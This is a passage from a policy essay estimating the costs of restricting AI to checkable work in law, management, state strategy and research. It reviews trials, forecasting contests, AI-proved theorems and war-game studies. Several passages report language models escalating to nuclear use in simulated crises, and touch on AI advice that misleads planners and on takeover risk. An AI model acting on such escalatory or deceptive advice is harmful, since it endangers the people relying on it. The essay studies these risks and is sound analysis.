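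The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. The people who most need advice are often the least able to check it. A language model can give a struggling shopkeeper ten plausible suggestions, but the shopkeeper still has to know which would suit the shop.

AI doesn't always hurt weaker users. Among the consultants designing a shoe, those who had scored in the bottom half beforehand gained the most, and in the Minnesota trial AI hurt the strong drafts rather than the weak ones. The results seem to differ because people used the output differently. When GPT-4's answer was already good, a weak consultant could hand it in almost unchanged and catch up with better colleagues. In Kenya the value came from choosing among the answers, and the AI did not supply the judgment for that. Management involves much more of this kind of choosing,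 so average gains from writing tasks probably overstate what less capable managers would lose under a ban, and some would be better off.

### The loss in money

A rough estimate of a profession's annual loss is

$$L = W \times h \times t \times f - E$$

where W is the wage bill, h is the share of working hours that AI can help with, t is the share of that time it saves, and f is the share of the help that falls on the forbidden side. E is the cost of errors that AI would have added, which a ban avoids.

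Only the total wages in law and management are well known. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 1,305,620 legal jobs in the United States in May 2025, with mean pay of $139,510, and 11,132,700 management jobs, with mean pay of $145,260. Total wages are therefore $182bn for law and $1,617bn for management.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
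| Hours AI can help with | 15% | 60% |
| Time saved in law | 12% | 37% |
| Time saved in management | 12% | 28% |
| Share of the help that a full ban forbids | 90% | 90% |
| Error costs, as a share of the gross gain | 50% | 10% |

The low and high figures for time saved in law are the smallest and largest savings in the Schwarcz trial. The high figure for management comes from the shoe task. Because the researchers picked that task to suit GPT-4, the low figure for management uses the low figure for law. The other rows are assumptions.

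The high estimate for law is $182bn × 60% × 37% × 90%, or $36bn, which falls to $33bn after subtracting a tenth for errors. The low estimate is $1.5bn. For management, the range is $13bn to $220bn. Together, the two professions would lose between $15bn and $253bn a year, or 0.8% to 14% of their pay.

The share of hours that AI can help with affects the total most. Raising it from 15% to 60%, with every other input at its low value, takes the total from $15bn to $58bn. The same test gives $35bn for time saved and $26bn for error costs. The share of hours also has the least evidence behind it. The trials can't supply it, because the researchers chose the tasks, and a trial of memo-writing doesn't show how much of a manager's week goes on memos. Since management's wage bill is nine times that of law, most of the uncertainty in the total comes from management, where the evidence is weaker.

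Errors could also cost far more than the table allows. In the brand task, consultants who had GPT-4 and the instructions finished about 11 minutes sooner than those without AI. At the mean wage of an American manager, $69.84 an hour, that time was worth $13. But they were 24.5 percentage points more likely to be wrong, so using AI paid off only if a wrong recommendation cost the company less than about $55. The break-even point is nearly the same for consultants with GPT-4 alone, who saved less time but made fewer mistakes than those who also had the instructions. The ban would have saved the company money on decisions like this one, where a mistake costs more than that.

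Correcting other omissions would raise the estimated loss. The wage figures leave out benefits, the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms, which matters a good deal in law. The formula also leaves out improvements in the quality of work. Finally, the estimate is for AI that assists people. If agents cut the time work takes by 90% in both professions, the loss would be about $790bn, with the other high-case inputs unchanged.

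An estimate based on wages also leaves out people who never hire a lawyer. Zhang, Esposito and Yang find that 16.8% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved a self-represented party in fiscal 2025. The share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. They estimate that it rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. AI is a likely cause, since several of the biggest increases were in cases that need a lot of drafting, but the study can't prove it. Household spending on legal services did not fall, so some of these people may otherwise have given up their claims. A ban would take away their drafting help without saving any lawyer's time. Some of that help is worth less than it appears, since there is evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

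Part of the loss from a ban has already happened, because some clients forbid their lawyers to use AI. In the model that Zhang, Esposito and Yang propose, a client allows AI on a matter if the expected benefit, b, is at least as large as the expected harm, which is a fraction ρ of the value at stake, v. The client therefore permits it when

$$v \le \frac{b}{\rho}$$

If AI saves $5,000 on a matter and the client expects using it to lose 1% of the matter's value, the client will allow it on matters worth up to $500,000. A ban would add little to the cost of larger matters, where clients would already refuse it. It would mostly raise the cost of cheaper, more routine work, where checking against documents is also easiest.

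### Drafts that a professional checks

Much of that routine work could continue under a rule that let AI write drafts as long as a named professional checked each one. The trial by Worledge and colleagues comes closest to testing this. When a company that has bought someone's debt sues and the debtor doesn't respond, a court in Los Angeles must confirm that the paperwork meets over a dozen requirements before it rules for the company. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 cases that such companies had won and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and another 10% should have ended in a smaller award.

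They then trained 66 law students to do the review and gave each student 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students also saw an AI recommendation on every requirement, with quotations that a program had located in the original filings. These students were 25.9% faster and 6% more accurate. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right.

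The check worked because the questions were narrow and the answers were in documents the AI had not written, which the loose version requires. But as with the buyer's contract clauses, accurate quotations can't show what the AI left out. Six cases had a flaw in the chain of ownership of the debt, and both groups found only half of them. The AI's mistakes were also unintentional, and nobody has run this trial with a system that picks quotations to mislead.

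Suppose that such a rule left 40% of AI's help forbidden in law and 70% in management, where fewer answers are in a file. These shares are guesses, but the pattern they produce is fairly robust:

| Annual loss | Full ban | Checked drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Law | $1.5bn–$33bn | $0.7bn–$15bn |
| Management | $13bn–$220bn | $10bn–$171bn |
| Both | $15bn–$253bn | $11bn–$186bn |

Allowing checked drafts would recover more than half of law's loss but less than a quarter of management's. The best lawyers would recover less. A researcher on the Schwarcz trial writes in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers.

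If a government accepted any draft that a professional had signed, including advice on which company to buy, management would lose very little, but the rule would let through the kind of advice that the restriction is meant to stop. The consultants in the brand task were qualified professionals who read GPT-4's output before they used it, and they would have signed it.

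## What governments, armed forces and companies would lose in strategy

Strategic work means choosing a course of action whose result depends on what other people choose. A foreign ministry preparing for trade talks has to forecast events that could change them, such as an election abroad. It also has to think of possible offers, predict how the other government would answer each one, and decide which to make. An army planning a campaign or a company entering a market does much the same. Most of these steps have some kind of check, but it is soft or comes late:

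| Step | Check | When the result comes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an event | The event itself | Days to years later |
| Generating options | A person reads the list | At once, but the reader can't see which options are missing |
| Predicting an opponent | The opponent's next move | Usually after one's own side has committed itself |
| Choosing | How things turn out | Later, and only for the option taken |

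Under the strict version of the restriction, AI could still do some of the staff work around these steps. For example, it could write a timetable for moving troops, because a program can confirm that the timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once. The loose version would also let AI make forecasts to inform decisions that people can still reverse when the predicted event arrives.

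Even when the outcome is known, it provides little evidence about the accuracy of a single forecast. Suppose an adviser tells the ministry that the other side has a 70% chance of accepting a deal, and the true chance is 60%. A refusal wouldn't reveal the error, because a 70% forecast allows for refusals. The ministry would need roughly 170 comparable negotiations to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level.

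### Forecasts

Forecasting is the part of strategy where AI has the best record. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who are unusually accurate at predicting events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions drawn from prediction markets and similar platforms, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster.

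The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In *Not So Fast*, the human forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although teams do better than individuals. The objection is fair, even though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting.

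Live contests don't have this problem. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports on a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to be significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. He had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans, and he now works with an AI forecasting company.

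A ministry that gave up AI could therefore get similarly accurate forecasts from people, but they would take longer and cost more. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The price is low for a trade deal, but the wait is too long for a government that has two days to answer an ultimatum.

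These tests may overstate how well AI would do on the ministry's own questions. Forecasters can see the current market price on ForecastBench's market questions, but a secret negotiation has no market price. Dominus (2026), a forum user who analysed the scores of 527 forecasters in August, found that none, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price it was shown. Humans and AI may therefore have drawn level partly because both stay close to the market. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

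The ministry also needs a conditional forecast of what the other side would do if the ministry gave way on steel tariffs. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to think AI still trails the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

Even a good conditional forecast might mislead. If governments tend to give way on steel when trade talks are already going badly, a concession predicts a poor deal without causing it. To measure the concession's effect, someone would have to run the same talks with and without it, changing nothing else, which is impossible in a real negotiation. The Forecasting Research Institute is making this kind of comparison in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and replay it with a single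 change.

The best forecasters sometimes all miss in the same direction. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November. A government that had planned its AI policy around that forecast would have relied on forecasters with an excellent general record, with no warning that they were less reliable in this field.

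### AI in charge of a company

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used data from a startup accelerator and a startup competition, and found that the language models of the time could generate and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

Newer tests put AI in charge of a simulated business, so each run ends with a clear score. *Business Arena* (August 2026) ran 15 frontier models in a simulated marketplace. The best model finished with an average net worth of $188,488 and the worst with $20,856. Just over half of all runs lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital in every trial. The best strategy designed by human experts earned more than twice the best model's average.

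In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (March 2026), two experienced finance professionals ran the same simulated company as the AI agents. They raised $207.1m, compared with the agents' $92.4m, and 75% of their attempts to raise money succeeded, compared with 24% of the agents'. Only 3.4% of their actions were attempts to raise money. Nearly all the rest went into closing the books, so they knew where the company stood and could wait until conditions were good. Two people are a very small sample, but their advantage came from timing, which negotiators also need. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other benchmarks, where frontier models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to adapt when competitors responded.

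On this evidence, a company that kept AI out of its strategy in mid-2026 lost little, and may have gained if it would otherwise have followed the AI's advice uncritically. That could change quickly, because much stronger models have appeared since then.

A simulator also makes part of the work verifiable, and so permitted. If a company writes down the rules of a model market, AI can search for the most profitable plan, and a program can rerun the plan to confirm the profit. People would then have to judge whether the model resembles the company's real market, in particular whether real competitors would behave like the simulated ones.

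### War games

Armed forces have long used war games to test plans and train officers, and researchers now run them with language models as players. The first results, all from models that are now obsolete, were alarming. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), five models each played eight imaginary nations through a 14-day crisis. All five tended to escalate suddenly, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis near Taiwan. GPT-4's rate of choosing an action was close to the experts' rate for only 10 of the 21 possible actions. The models also simulated teams of pacifists and teams of "aggressive sociopaths", and the choices of the two did not differ significantly.

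*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games. Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns, even when it was losing.

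The models were often good at predicting each other, but their forecasts could fail when the stakes were highest. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini cited this pattern and forecast a conventional attack on the next and final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini's method had worked for most of the game, so its record would have reassured anyone relying on it.

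Other researchers have found much less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the assigned goal caused the war.

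The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts. The models answered one question at a time, with no opponent. In crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They chose either to threaten or to use them in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

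An adviser that changes its answer when asked the same question again is a poor one, and a ministry that asks only once won't notice. Repeating the question takes little effort, but it catches only inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most consistent model in crises, also chose nuclear use most often. The benchmark has no correct answers, so Jensen and colleagues can't say whether a consistent model's answers were right.

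Comparing AI with people doesn't settle that either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as student teams in four crisis exercises. Each model made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second, which is about what random picks from three to six options would produce. These rates don't show whether the models chose better or worse than the students. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability and reasoned little about adversaries, very unlike the hawks in Payne's game.

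A model's strategic advice depends heavily on the setting, the goal and the wording, and a planner has no independent way to tell which version to believe. A war game run by AI can't provide that check. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) points out that in an open-ended game, a language model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. It argues that no such game should inform planning or policy without an auditable safety case (a documented argument that the game is safe to rely on), and that for now people should use these games only to look for faults in AI agents.

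### What states already do

Governments have started using language models in strategy without waiting for better evidence. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) says the US government was already using them to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI to bring AI agents into military planning, at first for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI staff also helped write the nuclear benchmark. In 2024 researchers with ties to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work and operational decisions that they had built on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download.

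Civilian use ranges from courts to prime ministers. China's Supreme People's Court told judges in December 2022 that AI could assist them but not decide cases. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend laws, and expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked ChatGPT for a second opinion.

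These announcements are evidence that governments want AI advice, but not that any government has made a better decision because of it. Writing laws 70% faster would save officials time, though the laws could be better or worse.

Governments have been somewhat more cautious about using AI in nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A general could still ask AI for options and read them to the president without breaking any of those promises, but the restriction would forbid it.

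### Why a state would refuse

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that each state tries to preserve its power relative to the others because no authority stands above them. They call the careful use of AI in command and control "increasingly essential for military strength". The Pentagon has already fallen out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and confining frontier AI to verifiable work would be much more restrictive than those limits.

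A simple model shows how relative gains affect the decision. Let g be what a state gains by using AI advice against a rival, r what it loses when the rival does the same, and e the expected cost of advice that turns out to be bad. The state's payoffs are:

| | Rival abstains | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **State abstains** | 0 | −r |
| **State uses AI** | g − e | g − e − r |

As long as g is greater than e, the state does better by using AI, whatever the rival does. But suppose the gain is purely relative, with g and r both 10, and that e is 2. Each side then gets −2 if both use AI and 0 if both abstain. A ban that both obeyed would leave them better off, but a state that obeyed it alone would get −10.

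The size of the loss depends on whether the rival complies. Strategic advice is easy to hide, because a ministry can consult a model privately and present the result as the work of its own staff. A state that expects its rival to cheat will see the restriction as a sacrifice it makes alone.

Some strategic gains are shared rather than relative. If AI helps two governments find a trade deal that suits both, r is negative and both lose something under a ban. The same is true of advice that prevents an accidental war.

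### Whether the advice is worth having

If e is larger than g, a state loses nothing by giving up AI advice, even when its rival keeps using it. Suppose AI improves nine decisions out of ten and spoils the tenth. It is worth using if the harm from the spoiled decision is less than nine times the average gain from the others. That is plausible for trade talks, where a bad clause may cost money but rarely endangers the country. It is hard to believe for a nuclear crisis, especially if the AI might be misaligned, so following AI advice blindly is most dangerous in the situations where states most want advice fast.

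Elbaum and Panter think the dangers are manageable. They reran the 2024 escalation game with a small open model and cut its average escalation score by 57% by adding a prompt to think about de-escalation. That is useful to a government that already knows it wants less escalation, but a model that can be prompted to escalate less could presumably also be prompted to escalate more. The experiment shows that users can steer the advice, but not whether the advice is right, because the game didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims.

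Human strategists are hard to check too, as Gooen notes, but a ministry knows something about its advisers' interests and past work. It also consults several people, who are unlikely to share the same hidden flaw, whereas copies of one model share all their flaws. If both sides in a crisis consulted the same model, they might make the same mistake at the same time.

People worried about AI risk make a better argument for keeping AI in strategy. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) distinguishes AI that helps people build technology from AI that helps them understand and predict the world. Building usually gives quicker feedback and is easier to model mathematically. The essay warns of a future in which people can use AI's full abilities for easily measured goals but not for hard-to-measure ones. For example, it is easier to tell whether a new technology works than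 whether a forecast of the harm from releasing it is correct.

The restriction would write that imbalance into law by letting engineers use AI to develop software and chips faster while barring officials from using it to decide what to do about the results. The essay gives a personal estimate that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from avoidable errors by people who don't want one, and that the risk would more than halve if people had reasonable beliefs about it. If that is even roughly right, good AI advice could be one of the most valuable things the restriction forbids. But it is hard to get AI advice that deserves trust. Until that is possible, a state could lose by banning AI from strategy or by relying on it, and nobody can say which loss would be larger.

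### Why there is no credible figure in money

The wage method that gave a rough range for law and management doesn't work for strategy. A negotiating team might cost £2m a year and settle terms worth billions, so the value of the time AI saves is trivial compared with what is at stake. Adding up each state's gains doesn't work either, because one side's gain is often the other's loss.

Rare disasters make the problem worse. If a war would cost $10 trillion, AI advice that lowered the yearly chance of it by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1bn a year, and advice that raised the chance by as much would cost $1bn a year. No experiment could detect a change that small, so it is not even known whether the total is a gain or a loss.

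Governments could measure smaller things instead. Officials could record forecasts on questions they actually face, some with AI and some without, and score them once the answers are in. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average of

$$(p - o)^2$$

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so a lower average is better. Over a few hundred questions, the difference between the two groups would show how much accuracy a ban would cost, at least on questions with short deadlines.

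For choices, an army could randomly assign planning staffs to work with or without AI in the same war game against human opponents. Experienced officers would then judge the plans without knowing which staff wrote them. A separate team should also plant misleading advice in some of the AI's answers and record how often the staff catch it. If the staff caught nearly all of it before committing to a plan, even when the team was trying hard to fool them, there would be a case for permitting some planning under the loose version.

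## What open-ended research would lose, including research on AI

A research project has four parts: someone chooses a question, designs a study, runs it and interprets the result. The restriction would affect each part differently because the checks differ. Suppose a laboratory wants a protein that stops a virus from entering human cells:

| Part | What AI might supply | Best check | Strict version | Loose version |
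|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Which step of the infection to block | Years of later work | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Designing | Candidate proteins to test | A laboratory test of each one | Forbidden | Permitted if the test is quick and a failure is harmless |
| Running | Code that processes the measurements | A trial on data with known answers | Permitted | Permitted |
| Interpreting | What the results mean for patients | Expert judgment, then clinical trials | Forbidden | Only claims that a scientist can compare with the data |

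Research has better checks than strategy because experiments, unlike negotiations, can usually be repeated. But most of these checks are delayed, and the strict version of confinement rules out delayed checks. Mathematics would lose the least, because once a person has chosen a theorem, a proof checker can verify its proof without human interpretation.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. A group of mathematicians had been working on such a proof since 2024. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, but the results that followed in the autumn were new. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. This conjecture, which dates from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus and implies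 two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis. OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version, as it explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs within hours of each other that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which calculations are hard. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains the conjecture with two calculations on a table of numbers. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that no efficient series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. According to 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, in China's Science and Technology Daily, no mathematician had checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand when it was released. The version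 in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, made a full hand check unnecessary for establishing that the theorem is true.

The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in the same week. A flaw in Lean could in theory have let a false proof through, but the Lean and Mathlib communities also ran two checkers that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

These results are the best test so far of a complaint Bob makes in Yudkowsky's dialogue. He says an AI confined to proving chosen theorems would be useless, because most of the work is in thinking up the theorems.

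The 2026 proofs fit his argument, since mathematicians had written down all of these problems long before, and few fields have a list of problems that precise. When OpenAI took on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, the question was already there. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company heard rumours on 1 September of solutions to two Millennium Prize problems, set a new model to work on the others, and announced a proof a week later. The effort used about 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars". The prize for the problem is $1m.

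The practical benefits of the mathematics have also been small so far. According to Quanta Magazine, VP ≠ VNP interests mostly complexity theorists for now. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true and had already worked out many of its consequences. Over a weekend in late November, rumours spread that Anthropic could break the encryption that protects the internet, but the algorithm it then announced would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

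Software is a better answer to Bob. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and it found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. Even the strict version would permit this work, which matters to anyone who uses the software. Checkable output is clearly useful, but these proofs don't show that it would help much in fields where the hard part is finding the right question.

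Yudkowsky reacted to the Riemann proof with alarm. Williams quotes him calling the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He worries about what else a system that can find such a proof might do, and the restriction would not address that directly because it governs use, not training. Williams also raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. In that case less would be lost under the restriction, since AI would be poor at much of the forbidden work anyway.

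### Proofs that people can't yet read

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a spreading view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for their real goal of human understanding, and are a worse proxy when AI can produce them without that understanding. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He put a readable proof about an idealised fluid first. A new Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy was clear but it still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only as computer code. Torres reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

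The restriction would hinder mathematicians most in explaining these proofs, because an explanation has only a soft check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) reports that all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof had passed Rubinstein's checks by the day after its release. He also began writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, a day later, had 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove. The strict version of the restriction would have let Rubinstein run the checks but not use AI to write the guide. The loose version would allow the guide if a number theorist compared it with published theorems and with the code that independent checkers had accepted.

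Comparing a formal proof with the written one takes real work. According to Torres's summary, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result didn't correspond to the written proof. The fact that the code had passed was therefore not a good reason to trust the written argument.

Without AI's help, people would have to explain the proofs at their own pace. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* describes how this already works at Axiom Math, where an AI system proves a theorem in Lean and mathematicians write the article explaining it. Five leading journals have accepted the results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts also worked through an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one of them called its implications "staggering".

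AI can produce proofs much faster than people can explain them. Huiberts (2026) complains in *This is normal bad work* that OpenAI spread 372 results over 719 files, gave too little credit for earlier ideas and left in errors serious enough to justify retraction. She argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it. A company that obeyed the strict version of the confinement would have to hire mathematicians to write the explanations, or leave a growing number of theorems that are true but hard to use.

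Mathematicians could still talk a problem through with AI on the way to a proof. Levent Alpöge, who made the Riemann proof with Claude, guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). No program could have checked that suggestion when Claude made it, but nobody had to rely on it. A bad suggestion would have wasted some of Alpöge's time, and the checker would have rejected any faulty proof that resulted. The restriction would forbid a biologist from having a very similar conversation with AI about the causes of a disease, because the biologist would have no such checker for the result.

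AI can sometimes find new theorems as well as prove them. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but came across a different new result. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. A proof checker can confirm that such a theorem is true but not that it is interesting, though in pure mathematics an uninteresting theorem usually does little harm.

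### Laboratory science

Biologists would keep a good deal of AI's help with computing. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude took just under four weeks to speed up more than 30 models that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules, making them about four times as fast on average. This work can be checked objectively, because a laboratory can run the old and new code on the same inputs and compare the answers.

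In earlier work, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing to design proteins that attach to each target. If the fourfold speed-up applied to all of that computing, the same search would cost up to $2,500 per target.

The designs themselves can only be checked later. Anthropic and the company Adaptyv Bio are running a competition that will test more than 5,000 protein designs in a laboratory. If a protein doesn't attach to its target, only one test is wasted, so the loose version would let AI design the proteins. The strict version would not, even though the test is a good one.

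A successful test doesn't make a design safe, however. IFP, an American think tank, notes that current models can design working viral genomes. A laboratory test showing that such a genome works would also show that it is dangerous. The restriction is aimed at AI that misleads its users, and it offers little protection against people who ask for something harmful and get it.

The larger loss in science would be AI's help in deciding what to test. Suppose each test costs £50,000 and one idea in ten succeeds, so a success costs £500,000 on average. If AI halves the cost of testing, a success costs £250,000. If AI also picks better ideas, so that two in ten succeed, the cost falls to £125,000. A laboratory that obeyed the restriction would have the cheaper tests but not the better choice of ideas, so a success would still cost it £250,000.

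It isn't clear how often AI picks better ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either an expert or a language model. Reviewers had preferred the model's ideas on paper, but once the ideas were carried out, the model's scores fell much further than the experts' and its lead disappeared. The study used an older model and covered only research on language processing, so it doesn't show how good the ideas of today's models are. But it shows that experts can misjudge an idea before anyone has tried it, which is a reason not to count their approval as a reliable check.

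### Choosing experiments in AI research

IFP divides the skills needed for AI research into software engineering and research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. The restriction would still let AI do much of the engineering. For example, engineers can measure whether new code trains the same model faster, and IFP reports that Anthropic's models now far outperform people at this kind of task.

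*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The study compared the model with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so it would need about 43 hours of computing to reach a result that took the best expert 100. The best model's efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the best model nine months earlier would have been less than a third as efficient as the best expert.

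These tasks are close to the boundary between permitted and forbidden work because they have scores. If a developer relies only on the score, an engineer can confirm the result by rerunning the winning experiment on data the AI has never seen, so the strict version would permit the work. But developers usually also want answers that they can't quickly test, such as whether a method will still work in a model 100 times larger, or why a promising idea failed. TasteVal's 2.3-fold gain is a poor estimate of the loss because a developer could keep part of that gain, but would also lose help with unscored work that TasteVal didn't measure.

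Accepting scores is also risky, because a model trained using an AI's recipe could score well and still have a flaw that the benchmark doesn't test for. Bob raised the same worry about letting an AI propose designs for other AIs.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Losing AI's help with AI research is different from losing its help with biology, because gains in AI research can compound. Better AI may help a developer choose better experiments, which lead to better AI. How much this already happens is disputed.

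In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

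The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in the few weeks after the October report, or he may have meant that models were coming out faster rather than improving faster. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

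METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found stronger evidence of a change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) uses OpenAI's published data on how well its models predict unseen text from the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures the error in those predictions, so lower is better. METR calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown.

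OpenAI's models are getting better at this task much faster than before, but the data don't show why. AI might have chosen better experiments, or it might only have written the code for experiments that people chose. IFP, citing Epoch AI, reports that independent tests of general ability had shown no acceleration by August. The cause matters because a developer that obeyed the restriction would keep any speed-up from well-tested code and lose only what comes from AI's judgment.

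### Two developers over three years

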